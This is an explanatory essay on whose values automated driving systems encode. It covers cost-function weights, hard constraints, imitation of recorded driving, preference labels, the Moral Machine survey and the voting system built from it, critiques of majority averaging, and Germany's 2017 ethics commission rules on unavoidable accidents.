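# Whose preferences a self-driving car encodes: public values, law and safety standards in automated driving

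## How a driving system comes to prefer one manoeuvre to another

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver watching. Its sensors and perception software detect the road and the people on it, and its driving policy uses that information to choose what the car does next. The policy usually chooses a trajectory, which is a path with its timing, such as where the car will be over the next five seconds. It chooses again many times a second.

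Many of these choices set one person's interest against another's. A car that waits for a hesitant pedestrian makes her safer but delays its passenger and the drivers behind. Traffic law settles only some of these conflicts. In *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, Urmson (2024) gives an example from Aurora, an American developer of self-driving lorries. The traffic code requires every driver to stop at a red light, but it does not specify how quickly a driver should slow down after another car cuts in.

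Somebody's judgment has to fill that gap, and it can enter the software in four ways. Engineers can write a formula that scores every trajectory, or they can write rules that some trajectories break. The software can learn to copy recorded human driving, or it can learn from people's verdicts on which of two manoeuvres is better. Most working systems combine several of these methods, but the methods draw on different people's judgment, so this section discusses them separately.

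### A formula and its weights

A cost function is a formula that gives each possible trajectory a number; the car takes the trajectory with the lowest. The usual form is a weighted sum, which Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, write out for the equivalent case of a reward:

cost = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Each f measures one feature of the trajectory, such as seconds of delay or harshness of braking. Each w is a weight that sets how much that feature counts relative to the others. Engineers use the same formula in reinforcement learning, where software improves by trial and error in simulation, but they call it a reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that a reward is a cost with its sign reversed.

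Suppose a car nears a pedestrian at the kerb who may step out. It can stop, slow down or continue. The cost of each manoeuvre is the delay in seconds plus w times the risk to the pedestrian, where w is the number of seconds of delay treated as equal to one unit of risk. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Manoeuvre | Delay (seconds) | Risk | Cost at w = 0.3 | Cost at w = 1 | Cost at w = 3 |
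|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6 | 0.5 | 6.15 | 6.5 | **7.5** |
| Slow | 2 | 2 | 2.6 | **4** | 8 |
| Continue | 0 | 6 | **1.8** | 6 | 18 |

With w = 0.3 the car continues, with w = 1 it slows, and with w = 3 it stops. It switches from continuing to slowing at w = 0.5, where the two options have equal totals (6w = 2 + 2w), and from slowing to stopping at about w = 2.67, where 2 + 2w = 6 + 0.5w. Stopping requires a larger w because slowing removes four units of risk and adds two seconds, while stopping removes only another 1.5 units and adds four more seconds.

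Measurements of the road alone cannot determine w. Better sensors would improve the estimate of risk, and crash records would help translate a risk of 2 into expected injuries, but neither would establish how many seconds of a passenger's time an injury is worth. Knox and colleagues suggest finding the points at which a formula ranks two outcomes equally, which they call indifference points, and comparing the risk those points imply with a risk that people actually accept. This was one of eight checks they ran on reward functions for driving from 19 papers. Most of the functions, and often all of them, failed the tests in the first three checks, including the one on risk. Knox and colleagues also looked for research on how to measure whether a formula matches the interests of the people it affects, and found none.

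*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that the Boston company Motional has driven for more than 500 miles around Las Vegas, and gives the weights of the cost function inside it. Jerk, the jolting that passengers feel when acceleration changes, has a weight of 0.05. Departing from the speed limit has a weight of 0.1, and collision has a weight of 10, multiplied by the square of the difference in speed. Bumping the car in front at one metre per second therefore adds a penalty of 10 in a single half-second step. Driving ten metres per second under the limit adds 1 per step, so five seconds of it add as much as the bump (leaving out discounting and a small bonus for driving near the limit). The formula includes the position and speed of whatever is ahead but not what it is, so the penalty for hitting a person is the same as for hitting a lorry at the same closing speed.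 That may matter little in a planner that only follows a lane and keeps its distance, but it shows that choosing the terms involves judgment, as choosing the weights does.

Engineers supply the judgment in a hand-written cost function, and they do not always explain it in much detail. *Planning by Simulation* (2024) uses five weights, from 1.0 for speed to −14.0 for collision risk, and explains them as "set by convention". Other researchers would let the user help set the weights. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model receives a description of the scene and a stated objective, and returns a whole number from 0 to 10 for every weight. A passenger in a hurry could then lower w at the kerb, though the pedestrian would bear the consequences.

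### Constraints and ranked rules

Engineers can also exclude some requirements from trade-offs by making them hard constraints, which eliminate any trajectory that violates them before the software compares the rest. Urmson calls such constraints invariants, and Aurora encodes the firm rules of the road this way. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, adds that many of the company's invariants cover events too rare for the software to learn from examples, such as wrong-way traffic on a motorway.

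At the kerb, a constraint might forbid any risk above 3. That rules out continuing, and slowing down is the fastest remaining choice. A limit of 1 would leave only stopping. The constraint replaces the weight with a threshold that somebody has to choose.

Designers can also rank the rules by priority, so that a lower rule counts only when two trajectories do equally well on the higher ones. If risk to the pedestrian ranks above delay, the car stops, even if that means waiting ten minutes for a tiny gain in safety. People rarely want that, so designers specify how close or how fast a car must come before it breaks a rule. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, study one such compromise, in which a driver attends to safety until it reaches a personal threshold and then to progress.

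Legislators make some of these judgments, because many of the rules come from traffic codes. Engineers and safety specialists make the rest when they choose which rules to code, set the thresholds and decide the order. Such specialists wrote Motional's formal rulebook, a set of ranked driving rules.

### Copying recorded driving

The third route is to learn from how people drive, without asking anyone what they value. Developers record people driving and train software to do likewise, either by reproducing the recorded trajectory or by inferring a cost function that gives that trajectory the lowest cost. The second method is called inverse reinforcement learning. Motional's planner uses it in its final step, after a search guided by the hand-written weights has proposed candidate trajectories. A scorer that Tomov and colleagues trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving then picks the most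 human-like candidate.

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* and find that imitation is still the dominant source of training. They also warn that a recording shows what one driver did on one occasion, not the best thing to do. Some of what drivers do is plainly undesirable, such as rolling through stop signs (Urmson's example), and software will copy it unless someone prevents it. Dangerous moments are also rare in ordinary driving, so there are few examples to imitate.

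A deeper problem with recovering values from behaviour is that one choice can fit many different weights. If a recorded driver slows at the kerb, her choice fits every w between 0.5 and about 2.67, so it rules out little but the extremes. Sarkar and colleagues met the same difficulty when they inferred the weights that drivers put on safety and progress in 4,396 real encounters at an intersection, a roundabout and a pedestrian crossing. They could find weights to explain every choice, but these mostly clustered near the two ends, as if drivers cared almost wholly about either safety or progress. Where speed made a difference, faster drivers appeared to care less about safety.

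Part of that split probably comes from the method. Out of all the weights that fitted a choice, Sarkar and colleagues picked those that made the choice look best, which pushes the estimate towards one end of the range or the other. But w also depends on speed and situation, so it is hard to settle on a single value for human drivers. At the crossing, the model with a safety threshold predicted drivers' behaviour better than the weighted sum did. *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (2022) reports that weights learned from human driving reduced planning errors compared with hand-tuned ones, but cautions that they may not match the weights human drivers actually use.

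The judgment comes from the recorded drivers and from whoever decided they were experts. Pedestrians appear in the data only through the drivers' reactions to them.

### Learning from preference labels

A preference label records a person's judgment that one trajectory is better than another, or the score a person gives to a single trajectory. Software can learn a cost function from many such labels, much as developers train chatbots on people's ratings of answers. Helou and colleagues compare labels with recorded driving, which is more realistic. Labels can cover rare and dangerous scenes, because a simulator can play the same scene several ways, but people watching a simulation find it hard to judge speed and comfort. Bagnell says that Aurora trains mostly on expert driving and has annotators label virtual tests for situations that few drivers have met.

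The developer chooses the question that raters answer, and that choice affects which preferences the system learns. *DriveDPO* (2025) criticises an earlier system for training on preferences about driving style without explicitly considering safety. Preferring the smoother of two rides does not mean a rater has agreed to pass closer to a cyclist.

The label does not always come from a person, either. For *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, people annotated road conditions, important objects and the causes of a manoeuvre, while a general-purpose vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, produced further labels in bulk. These labels describe and explain driving but do not rank it. *DriveReward* (2026) comes closer to automating the ranking. It uses a model that predicts scores for trajectories as the reward in training, which improved safety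 across several driving models but slightly reduced efficiency.

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning cut the rate at which its model left the road from 24% to 12%, while progress along the route fell from 54% to 48% and close encounters rose modestly. These figures measure the trade-off well, but as in the kerb example, someone still has to decide whether to accept it.

### How current systems combine the routes

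The most detailed recent accounts come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that generates trajectories and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. The company once relied heavily on recordings of manual driving, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds the mileage in those recordings. The driving policy also trains by reinforcement learning in simulation, where its actions earn rewards or penalties. A second model, the Critic, flags poor driving, and the company generates better alternatives for the policy to learn from.

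Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the verification layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that fail. Waymo tunes the Critic to catch unsafe or unlawful driving, as well as jerky turns and uncomfortable braking. So hard constraints filter the output, while the system learns the finer trade-offs between caution, progress and comfort in training. As the share of human recordings shrinks, those trade-offs depend less on the recorded drivers and more on the people who tune the Critic. Waymo mentions feedback from riders and communities as another input. Neither post gives the size of any reward or penalty, so an outsider cannot work out Waymo's equivalent of w.

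Aurora and Motional have both described designs that propose many trajectories and then rank them. Aurora ranks them using invariants and a cost learned from expert drivers. Motional describes its newer planner as a generator and ranker that mimics human driving, with reinforcement learning added. Other developers prefer "end-to-end" systems, in which one neural network turns sensor data into steering. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes their usual training as imitation of good human drivers, followed by reinforcement learning on rare, dangerous cases. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single such system brings its own risks. He was speaking about competitors, but his objection also has some force for values, because a preference spread across a network's parameters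 is much harder to find and inspect than a rule that engineers wrote down.

### Who bears, who is asked, who decides

In the kerb example, the pedestrian bears the risk and the passenger bears the delay, but neither chose w. Knox and colleagues list many others with a stake in how a car drives, including cyclists, residents, taxi companies, manufacturers and regulators, and expect the proper weight of each to vary with the vehicle and the region. Three questions about these stakeholders are easy to confuse: who bears the effects of a choice, whom the developer consulted, and who has the authority to decide.

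The people consulted about how a car should drive are often not the people with authority over it. A company that pays raters consults them but keeps the authority, because it wrote the question and can discard the replies. When a developer uses recorded driving, it treats the drivers' behaviour as an answer, though nobody consulted them in any ordinary sense. A parliament has authority over traffic law whether or not it consulted pedestrians, and an online poll can consult many people who will never encounter the car. Helou and colleagues write that "there is no objectively best way to drive". If they are right, more data will not settle who should have authority.

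How a car behaves is also separate from how safe it must be before it may operate. A car with w = 3 might stop for every pedestrian it detects and still be unfit for the road because it misses too many. Another with w = 1 might pass people at the kerb faster than they would like, even if it very rarely crashes. The decision to permit a system usually rests on comparing it with a safety benchmark, which may be a driver or an accident rate. Waymo uses human drivers as the benchmark when it claims a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes, a figure that does not describe any particular manoeuvre. The company says that it deploys a new version of its software only after using its safety framework to confirm "the absence of unreasonable risk". Deciding which risks are unreasonable is as much a value judgment as choosing w. In Waymo's account the company makes that judgment, but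 a government can also make it, by statute or as a condition of a licence.

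## The Moral Machine and the voting system built from its answers

In June 2016 a team centred on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everyone. It became one of the largest studies of moral preferences. A second team, which included several of the same people, then used the answers to build a system that makes such choices by a kind of vote. Together, the projects suggest that everyone's judgment should go into a car.

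### What visitors saw

In every scenario, a car's brakes had failed, and one group of characters would die if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) shows a case in which staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors saw a picture of each outcome and clicked on one to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" They could also press a button for a written description.

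The site filled each group with one to five characters from 20 types, including a pregnant woman, a doctor, a criminal and a dog. A session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six attributes, with two dilemmas for each: species (humans or pets), number of characters, age, sex, physical fitness and social status. In those twelve, the site also randomly varied which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether the people at risk were pedestrians or passengers, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The remaining dilemma was entirely random. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas.

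The analysis used 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. By December 2017 the site had received over four million visitors, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car’s Moral Compass*.

To separate the effects of the attributes, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each one. This is the difference an attribute makes to a group's chance of being spared, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. For age it was 0.49, so visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Since one of the two groups always died, visitors must have spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%.

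An AMCE does not measure how many people hold a preference. It would be the same 0.49 if about three-quarters of visitors always saved the young and the rest always saved the old, or if every visitor saved the young in about three dilemmas out of four. Only the first population contains a minority that consistently disagrees.

### What they preferred

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) lists the nine preferences from strongest to weakest. Visitors favoured humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the elderly, people obeying the law over people breaking it, high social status over low, the fit over the overweight, women over men, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course over swerving. Awad and colleagues proposed the preferences for humans, for more lives and for the young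 as building blocks for discussing policy. They considered the preferences for pedestrians and for staying on course too weak to be much use.

About 493,000 visitors also answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics changed any effect by as much as 0.1, and none reversed a preference.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters by the similarity of their nine effects. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with a history of French rule. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern visitors also had unusually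 strong preferences for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reproduces the project's scores for four countries. The scores range from 0 for the country with the weakest preference among the 117 ranked to 1 for the country with the strongest.

| Preference | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
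|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| High status over low | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's 0.00 means that visitors from every other ranked country had at least as strong a preference for saving more lives, not that Japanese visitors were indifferent to the number of deaths.

Some of the national differences follow known social ones. Visitors from individualistic cultures more strongly preferred to save the greater number, while visitors from collectivist cultures, which emphasise respect for elders, favoured the young less. Those from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality also treated rich and poor characters more unequally. Awad and colleagues take these patterns as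 evidence that the data are reliable, and I think that is fair as far as measurement goes. But if living with inequality makes people more willing to save an executive than a homeless person, a car that followed their answers would reproduce that inequality on the road.

### Turning the answers into a vote

Aggregation turns many people's preferences into one ranking or choice. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) wanted to aggregate visitors' answers to the Moral Machine so that a car could choose between groups that no visitor had compared. Their procedure has four steps.

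The first step is to collect comparisons, and they used 18,254,285 from 1,303,778 voters, about 14 each. They described each outcome x by 23 numbers: a count for each of the 20 types of character, the total number of characters, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally.

The second step fits a model to each voter. Noothigattu and colleagues chose the Thurstone-Mosteller model, in which a person's opinion of an outcome varies a little each time she considers it:

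U(x) = β·x + noise

U(x) is the value she puts on the outcome at that moment. β is a list of 23 weights, one for each number in x, and β·x is the weighted sum of those numbers, like the reward described earlier. The noise follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a variance of ½, and is independent for each outcome. The probability that she prefers x to another outcome z is then

P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

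where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, she is as likely to choose one as the other. If x leads by 0.67, she chooses it about 75% of the time, and if it leads by 2, about 98%. For each voter, the software finds the β that makes her recorded answers most probable.

The third step averages the models of all N voters:

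β̂ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

Here each β is one voter's whole list of weights. This averaging happens in advance because a car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million models. In the fourth step, the car calculates β̂·x for each outcome it could cause and chooses the outcome with the highest value. Noothigattu and colleagues intended this only for cases in which every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle the matter.

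Noothigattu and colleagues introduced the idea of swap-dominance to connect choosing the highest average score with voting. An option a swap-dominates b if every ranking that puts a above b has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. They proved that in a Thurstone-Mosteller model the option with the highest average score swap-dominates all the others. They also proved that a voting rule will choose this option, or tie it for first, if the rule treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in somebody's ranking. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so once the averaged model is in place, the designers' choice among them hardly affects the result.

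They then tested how much the averaging had distorted the result. In 3,000 test cases, they compared the averaged model's choice with the winner of a vote among the individual models. The two matched in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. These figures measure how well the averaged model summarises the individual models, not how accurately the system predicts what people want, so they could be high even if the individual models were poor.

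The quality of the individual models is less certain. In simulations with invented voters, 30 comparisons per voter were enough to identify the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 comparisons raised that to 92.4%. Moral Machine visitors supplied about 14 comparisons each. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too few, but point to later work that improved predictions by assuming voters' preferences have a common distribution.

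### Voting at the kerb

The choice of voting rule matters much more when people vote directly. In the earlier example of a car approaching a pedestrian at the kerb, three parties might rank the car's options. The passenger wants to keep moving. The road authority wants traffic to flow but objects most to a car that does not slow down. The pedestrian wants the car to stop or, failing that, to keep going, because a car that merely slows leaves her unsure whether to cross.

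| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Continue | Slow | Stop |
| Road authority | Slow | Stop | Continue |
| Pedestrian | Stop | Continue | Slow |

Continuing beats slowing by two votes to one, because the passenger and the pedestrian both prefer it. Slowing beats stopping by the same margin, and so does stopping against continuing. The majority's preferences are circular, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied such cases.

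Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result, because the option held back until last wins. If the group first votes between slowing and stopping, slowing wins and then loses to continuing. If it first votes between continuing and slowing, continuing wins and then loses to stopping. If it first votes between stopping and continuing, stopping wins and then loses to slowing.

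Other rules don't need an order, but they give different results. Suppose 40 of 100 voters share the passenger's ranking, 35 the road authority's and 25 the pedestrian's. Plurality voting counts only first choices, so the car continues. A Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. Slowing gets 110 points, continuing 105 and stopping 85, so the car slows down. The Copeland rule counts how many rivals each option beats in head-to-head votes. Each option beats one other, so all three tie.

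None of these options swap-dominates the others, in either the group of three or the group of 100. Averaging hides the problem because a single set of scores cannot form a cycle. If continuing scores higher than slowing, and slowing higher than stopping, then continuing must score higher than stopping. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the voting rules agree under their averaged model, but the rules might not agree when applied to real voters. Their test on the Moral Machine data compared the averaged model only with a Borda count.

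Averaging also takes strength of preference into account. If each of the three original voters gives 2 points to her first choice, 1 to her second and 0 to her third, every option totals 3. Doubling the pedestrian's points makes stopping win with 5, while doubling the passenger's instead gives continuing the same winning total. In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a voter who answers consistently has larger scores, because a wide gap between two options' scores makes the choice between them almost certain. A passenger who always picks the quickest option would therefore count for more than a pedestrian whose choices vary more, which seems hard to justify.

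### Why ask the public at all

Noothigattu and colleagues start from the problem that there is no agreed moral truth to program. Ethicists have disagreed about fundamental principles for centuries, but self-driving cars have to be programmed now. They suggest using society's opinion in place of the missing principles. They also cite a hope that individual moral mistakes will cancel out when many people's views are combined. That works for mistakes that point in different directions, but averaging won't remove a prejudice that most voters share.

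Savulescu and colleagues add that turning to moral philosophy would not remove personal intuition from the process. Ethical theories rely on intuitions too, and the philosophers who hold these intuitions are a small and unusual group. Experiments have found that philosophers' judgments, like other people's, shift with the wording of a question. Savulescu and colleagues also argue that the public in a liberal democracy should have some part in shaping policy, so matching public preferences counts at least somewhat in a policy's favour.

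Awad and colleagues rely more on public acceptance. They argue that even a perfect solution by ethicists would be useless if citizens disliked it and refused to use the cars. I think this is a good reason to find out what the public thinks but a weaker reason to do what it prefers, partly because people want different things as citizens and as customers. Savulescu and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which 76% of participants said that cars should save the most lives. When participants rated their willingness to buy on a scale up to 100, a car that protected them and their families scored 50 and a car that would sacrifice them scored 19. A developer who cared only about buyers' acceptance would protect the passenger, whatever those buyers had said about cars in general.

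### Who answered, and what they could say

Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, and many were men in their twenties and thirties. Awad and colleagues accept that the sample may not represent any country's population, but say that the demographic groups in it had similar preferences and that national differences match earlier research on culture. Savulescu and colleagues find this reasonably reassuring, but I find it less so. An elderly woman who finds a viral website about self-driving cars and plays through 13 fatal crashes may not think like other elderly women, and comparing her answers with those of young men on the same site cannot show whether she does. National samples also ranged in size from 101 respondents to 448,125.

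A representative sample would still have faced artificial questions. The site told visitors exactly who would die and what sort of people they were, whereas a real car has only estimates of both. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the study manageable. They also argue that society should agree on what to do in such dilemmas, even if they rarely occur.

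The larger difficulty is that rare dilemmas are a poor guide to common ones. At the kerb, the car has to weigh a few seconds of delay against a small chance of injury. No Moral Machine scenario contains a delay, a minor injury or an uncertain outcome, so the 40 million answers do not help an engineer set w. Noothigattu and colleagues describe their options as too coarse, with no information about probabilities or degrees of harm. Awad and colleagues note that cars will have to divide risk among road users even when harm is only possible. Their survey may suggest how people regard the different parties, but learning how much risk people accept would take a different survey.

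The researchers also decided which preferences people could express. Visitors could favour a doctor or an athlete, but they had no way to favour their own ethnic group. Savulescu and colleagues point out that smaller studies suggest many people would favour compatriots and some would discriminate by race or disability. A car's designers would be expected to ignore such answers, even from a large majority. If designers can discard preferences about race, they need a reason to keep those about wealth, sex and body size. Germany's ethics commission had already rejected distinctions based on personal features in 2017. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should help determine who lives, but the model they fitted includes both.

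### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how Noothigattu and colleagues' averaging treats people who disagree with the majority. They imagined a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences. If each group's weights are drawn as an arrow of fixed length, the angle between the arrows measures how far the groups disagree. They agree on every choice at 0°, disagree on half of all choices at 90°, and disagree on every choice at 180°.

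The system adds the arrows together in proportion to the size of each group, and the car follows the direction of the result. Feffer and colleagues worked out how often the minority gets its way in the cases where the two groups disagree:

share of disputes won = (angle between result and majority) ÷ (angle between minority and majority)

For a minority of 30%, the formula gives the following figures.

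| Angle between the groups | Choices in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

A proportional system would give the minority 30% in every row. Averaging gives it less, and the shortfall grows as the groups' preferences diverge. When the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, most of the smaller arrow cancels part of the larger one, and the result stays close to the majority's position.

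These results assume that everyone answers honestly. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, because a group can pull the result towards its real position by claiming a more extreme one. Feffer and colleagues proved that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can find a report that makes the result match its true preferences exactly. In every equilibrium, where neither group could do better by changing its report, the majority wins all the disputes. With a minority of 30%, an equilibrium exists only if the angle is below about 155°.

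The model is deliberately simple. Real groups contain a mixture of views, and the Moral Machine's visitors clicked on pictures instead of reporting weights. They also had little reason to exaggerate, since no car was going to follow their answers, though that would change if a regulator promised to adopt the results. The finding about honest voters is harder to dismiss. Its importance depends on the angle, which is probably small among the Moral Machine's demographic groups because they all leaned the same way on all nine attributes. The angle could be much wider for a group that the survey did not cover, such as disabled people, or on a question that it did not include, such as how long a car should wait for someone who walks slowly.

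Feffer and colleagues considered two replacements for the mean. The first, taking the median of each weight separately, removes the incentive for any one person to lie. But in their two-group model the median is always the majority's position, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. The second is to pick one person at random and adopt her preferences. A minority of 30% then has a 30% chance of deciding, and nobody gains by lying. Economists have long found this method unattractive because it leaves so much to chance and ignores everyone else's opinion.

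Because a fleet of cars makes many decisions, another approach is to give each group a fair share of them over time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests voting rules meant to do this, using preferences learned from the Moral Machine. In that test, a single combined model performed much like a rule that picks the option with the most approval, which suggests that the combined model favoured the largest groups. Proportional rules might do better, but their fairness would be odd when the decisions are about who dies, because a pedestrian who is killed gains nothing if the next decision goes her group's way.

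### From preferences to reasons

A click on the Moral Machine records what someone preferred but not why. The respondent may have thought carefully about the choice or may have been in a bad mood. Savulescu and colleagues cite research in which mood and wording changed people's answers to similar dilemmas. They also quote the philosopher John Harris, who called the idea of deciding who lives by sampling individual preferences "outrageous in the extreme". Harris considers the survey useless to policymakers because preferring to spare one person does not justify killing another.

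Awad and colleagues never claimed that it was a justification. They write that policymakers should not treat their data as "the final word on societal preferences", and that public opinion need not be the main arbiter of ethical policy, but that officials should know when they are departing from it. A government that gives children no special priority, for instance, should be ready to explain its reasons and to face public anger after a child dies. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, members of the team call the role of crowdsourced ethics "modest yet valuable". This reply meets most of Harris's objection by giving up the idea of a car that follows the vote, so it defends the survey much better than the voting system.

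It also leaves open how officials should use what they learn. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) proposes asking people about short scenarios in which values conflict, then using machine learning to extract general principles from the answers. Officials could at least read and debate such principles, which is hard to do with a list of 23 averaged weights.

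Savulescu and colleagues go further and propose a procedure for deciding which preferences deserve any influence, which they call collective reflective equilibrium in practice. The name comes from the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her moral principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together. The collective version starts from the public's judgments instead, and aims to produce a policy without settling which moral theory is true.

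In the first stage, researchers check whether the sample represents the population, whether participants understood the questions and had time to think, and whether rewording the questions changes their answers. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what people do. In the second stage, deliberators test the preferences that pass this screening against the main ethical theories and existing guidelines. They give more weight to a preference that several theories support, and reject one that most theories condemn, however popular it is. Members of the public can take part through citizens' juries, and workshops on self-driving vehicles in Britain have used a deliberative approach. Policymakers and experts then make the final judgment.

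Applied to three of the Moral Machine's preferences, the test against theories gives roughly these results.

| Public preference | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | Objects to sacrificing some people for the good of others | Supports | Supports |
| Young over old | Rejects | Supports | Plausibly supports |
| Women over men | Rejects | Rejects, unless sex affects total well-being | Rejects |

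Kantian ethics here means treating everyone as equal in dignity and not trading one person's rights for another's benefit. Under utilitarianism, the right choice is the one that produces the most well-being, and young people usually have more of it ahead of them. In the simplified contractualism that Savulescu and colleagues use, the right choice is the one people would make if they did not know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian. They would want the greater number saved, because that improves their own chance of survival.

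The procedure deals easily with the preference for women, which no theory supports, but has more trouble with age. Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no ready method for handling a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject, and the preference for the young is both one of the strongest in the survey and one of the most disputed in theory. They suggest that deliberators could give more weight to the theories that better reflect public views, but that would let the public's preference influence the result again, indirectly. Somebody also has to choose the theories. Savulescu and colleagues favour those that moral philosophers take seriously, which gives considerable power to the small and unusual group whose intuitions they had warned against relying on. I still think their procedure improves on a direct vote, because people who reject a preference must say why,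 and others can challenge their reasons.

### The answers as a target for machines

Recent work has also used the Moral Machine to test AI systems. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) had language models judge 10,000 scenarios that varied the same nine attributes. The researchers calculated each model's nine AMCEs and measured their distance from the human ones, treating a shorter distance as closer alignment with human preferences.

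*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) criticises studies of this general kind for implicitly treating human consensus as a moral standard. It also reports that when researchers gave the Moral Machine's dilemmas to AI agents, the agents' judgments varied substantially with the model's design and training. Studies of AI agents cannot confirm or overturn the original findings about people, because they have no new human participants.

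*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes putting human preferences back into the car by training its crash decisions on preference labels. The paper argues that the conflict between what people want from cars in general and what they want from their own is part of moral reasoning rather than a failure of it. That may be true of people, but a car can only do one thing in a given crash, so the training would have to resolve the conflict in somebody's favour.

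Using the human answers as a target also ignores the caution with which Awad and colleagues published them. The language-model experiment measures the distance between a model's answers and the human ones across all nine attributes, including social status and physical fitness. If two models differed only in that the first ignored social status and the second favoured the rich as much as the visitors had, the second would count as better aligned.

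## German law on unavoidable accidents and planners that divide risk

Germany asked a committee of experts much the same question as the Moral Machine's, and parliament later wrote part of their answer into law. In 2016 the federal transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its fourteen members included professors of law, philosophy and business ethics, an auxiliary bishop, a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research, the president of the country's automobile club and the chairman of its federation of consumer organisations. No organisation of pedestrians or cyclists had a seat. The commission's 2017 report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, sets out 20 rules.

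### What the commission decided

Rule 7 puts human life above property and animals, so a car must accept damage to either if that prevents injury to a person. The commission knew that damage to property can also hurt people, for instance if a road tanker spills its oil or a city loses its electricity. It kept the rule because cars could follow it with current technology and because it would prevent the most harm in most cases.

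Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident, so a German car could not favor the young, as visitors to the Moral Machine preferred. The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission reconciled these two statements, which seem to conflict, by considering when the decision is made.

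The ban on offsetting follows a 2006 judgment in which the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that treats them as mere instruments. An engineer who programs a car long before a crash is in a different position, because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. If the program lowers everyone's risk, then when it is written, it serves the interests even of the person it later harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. The commission also required the programming to reduce the risk to every road user equally.

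The commission accepted this argument only in part. It refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. If several people are already in danger, choosing the course that kills the fewest seemed reasonable to the commission, but its members could not fully agree and recommended further study. So a car heading for three people must not swerve into a bystander, but the commission left open what a car should do if it will hit somebody whichever way it steers.

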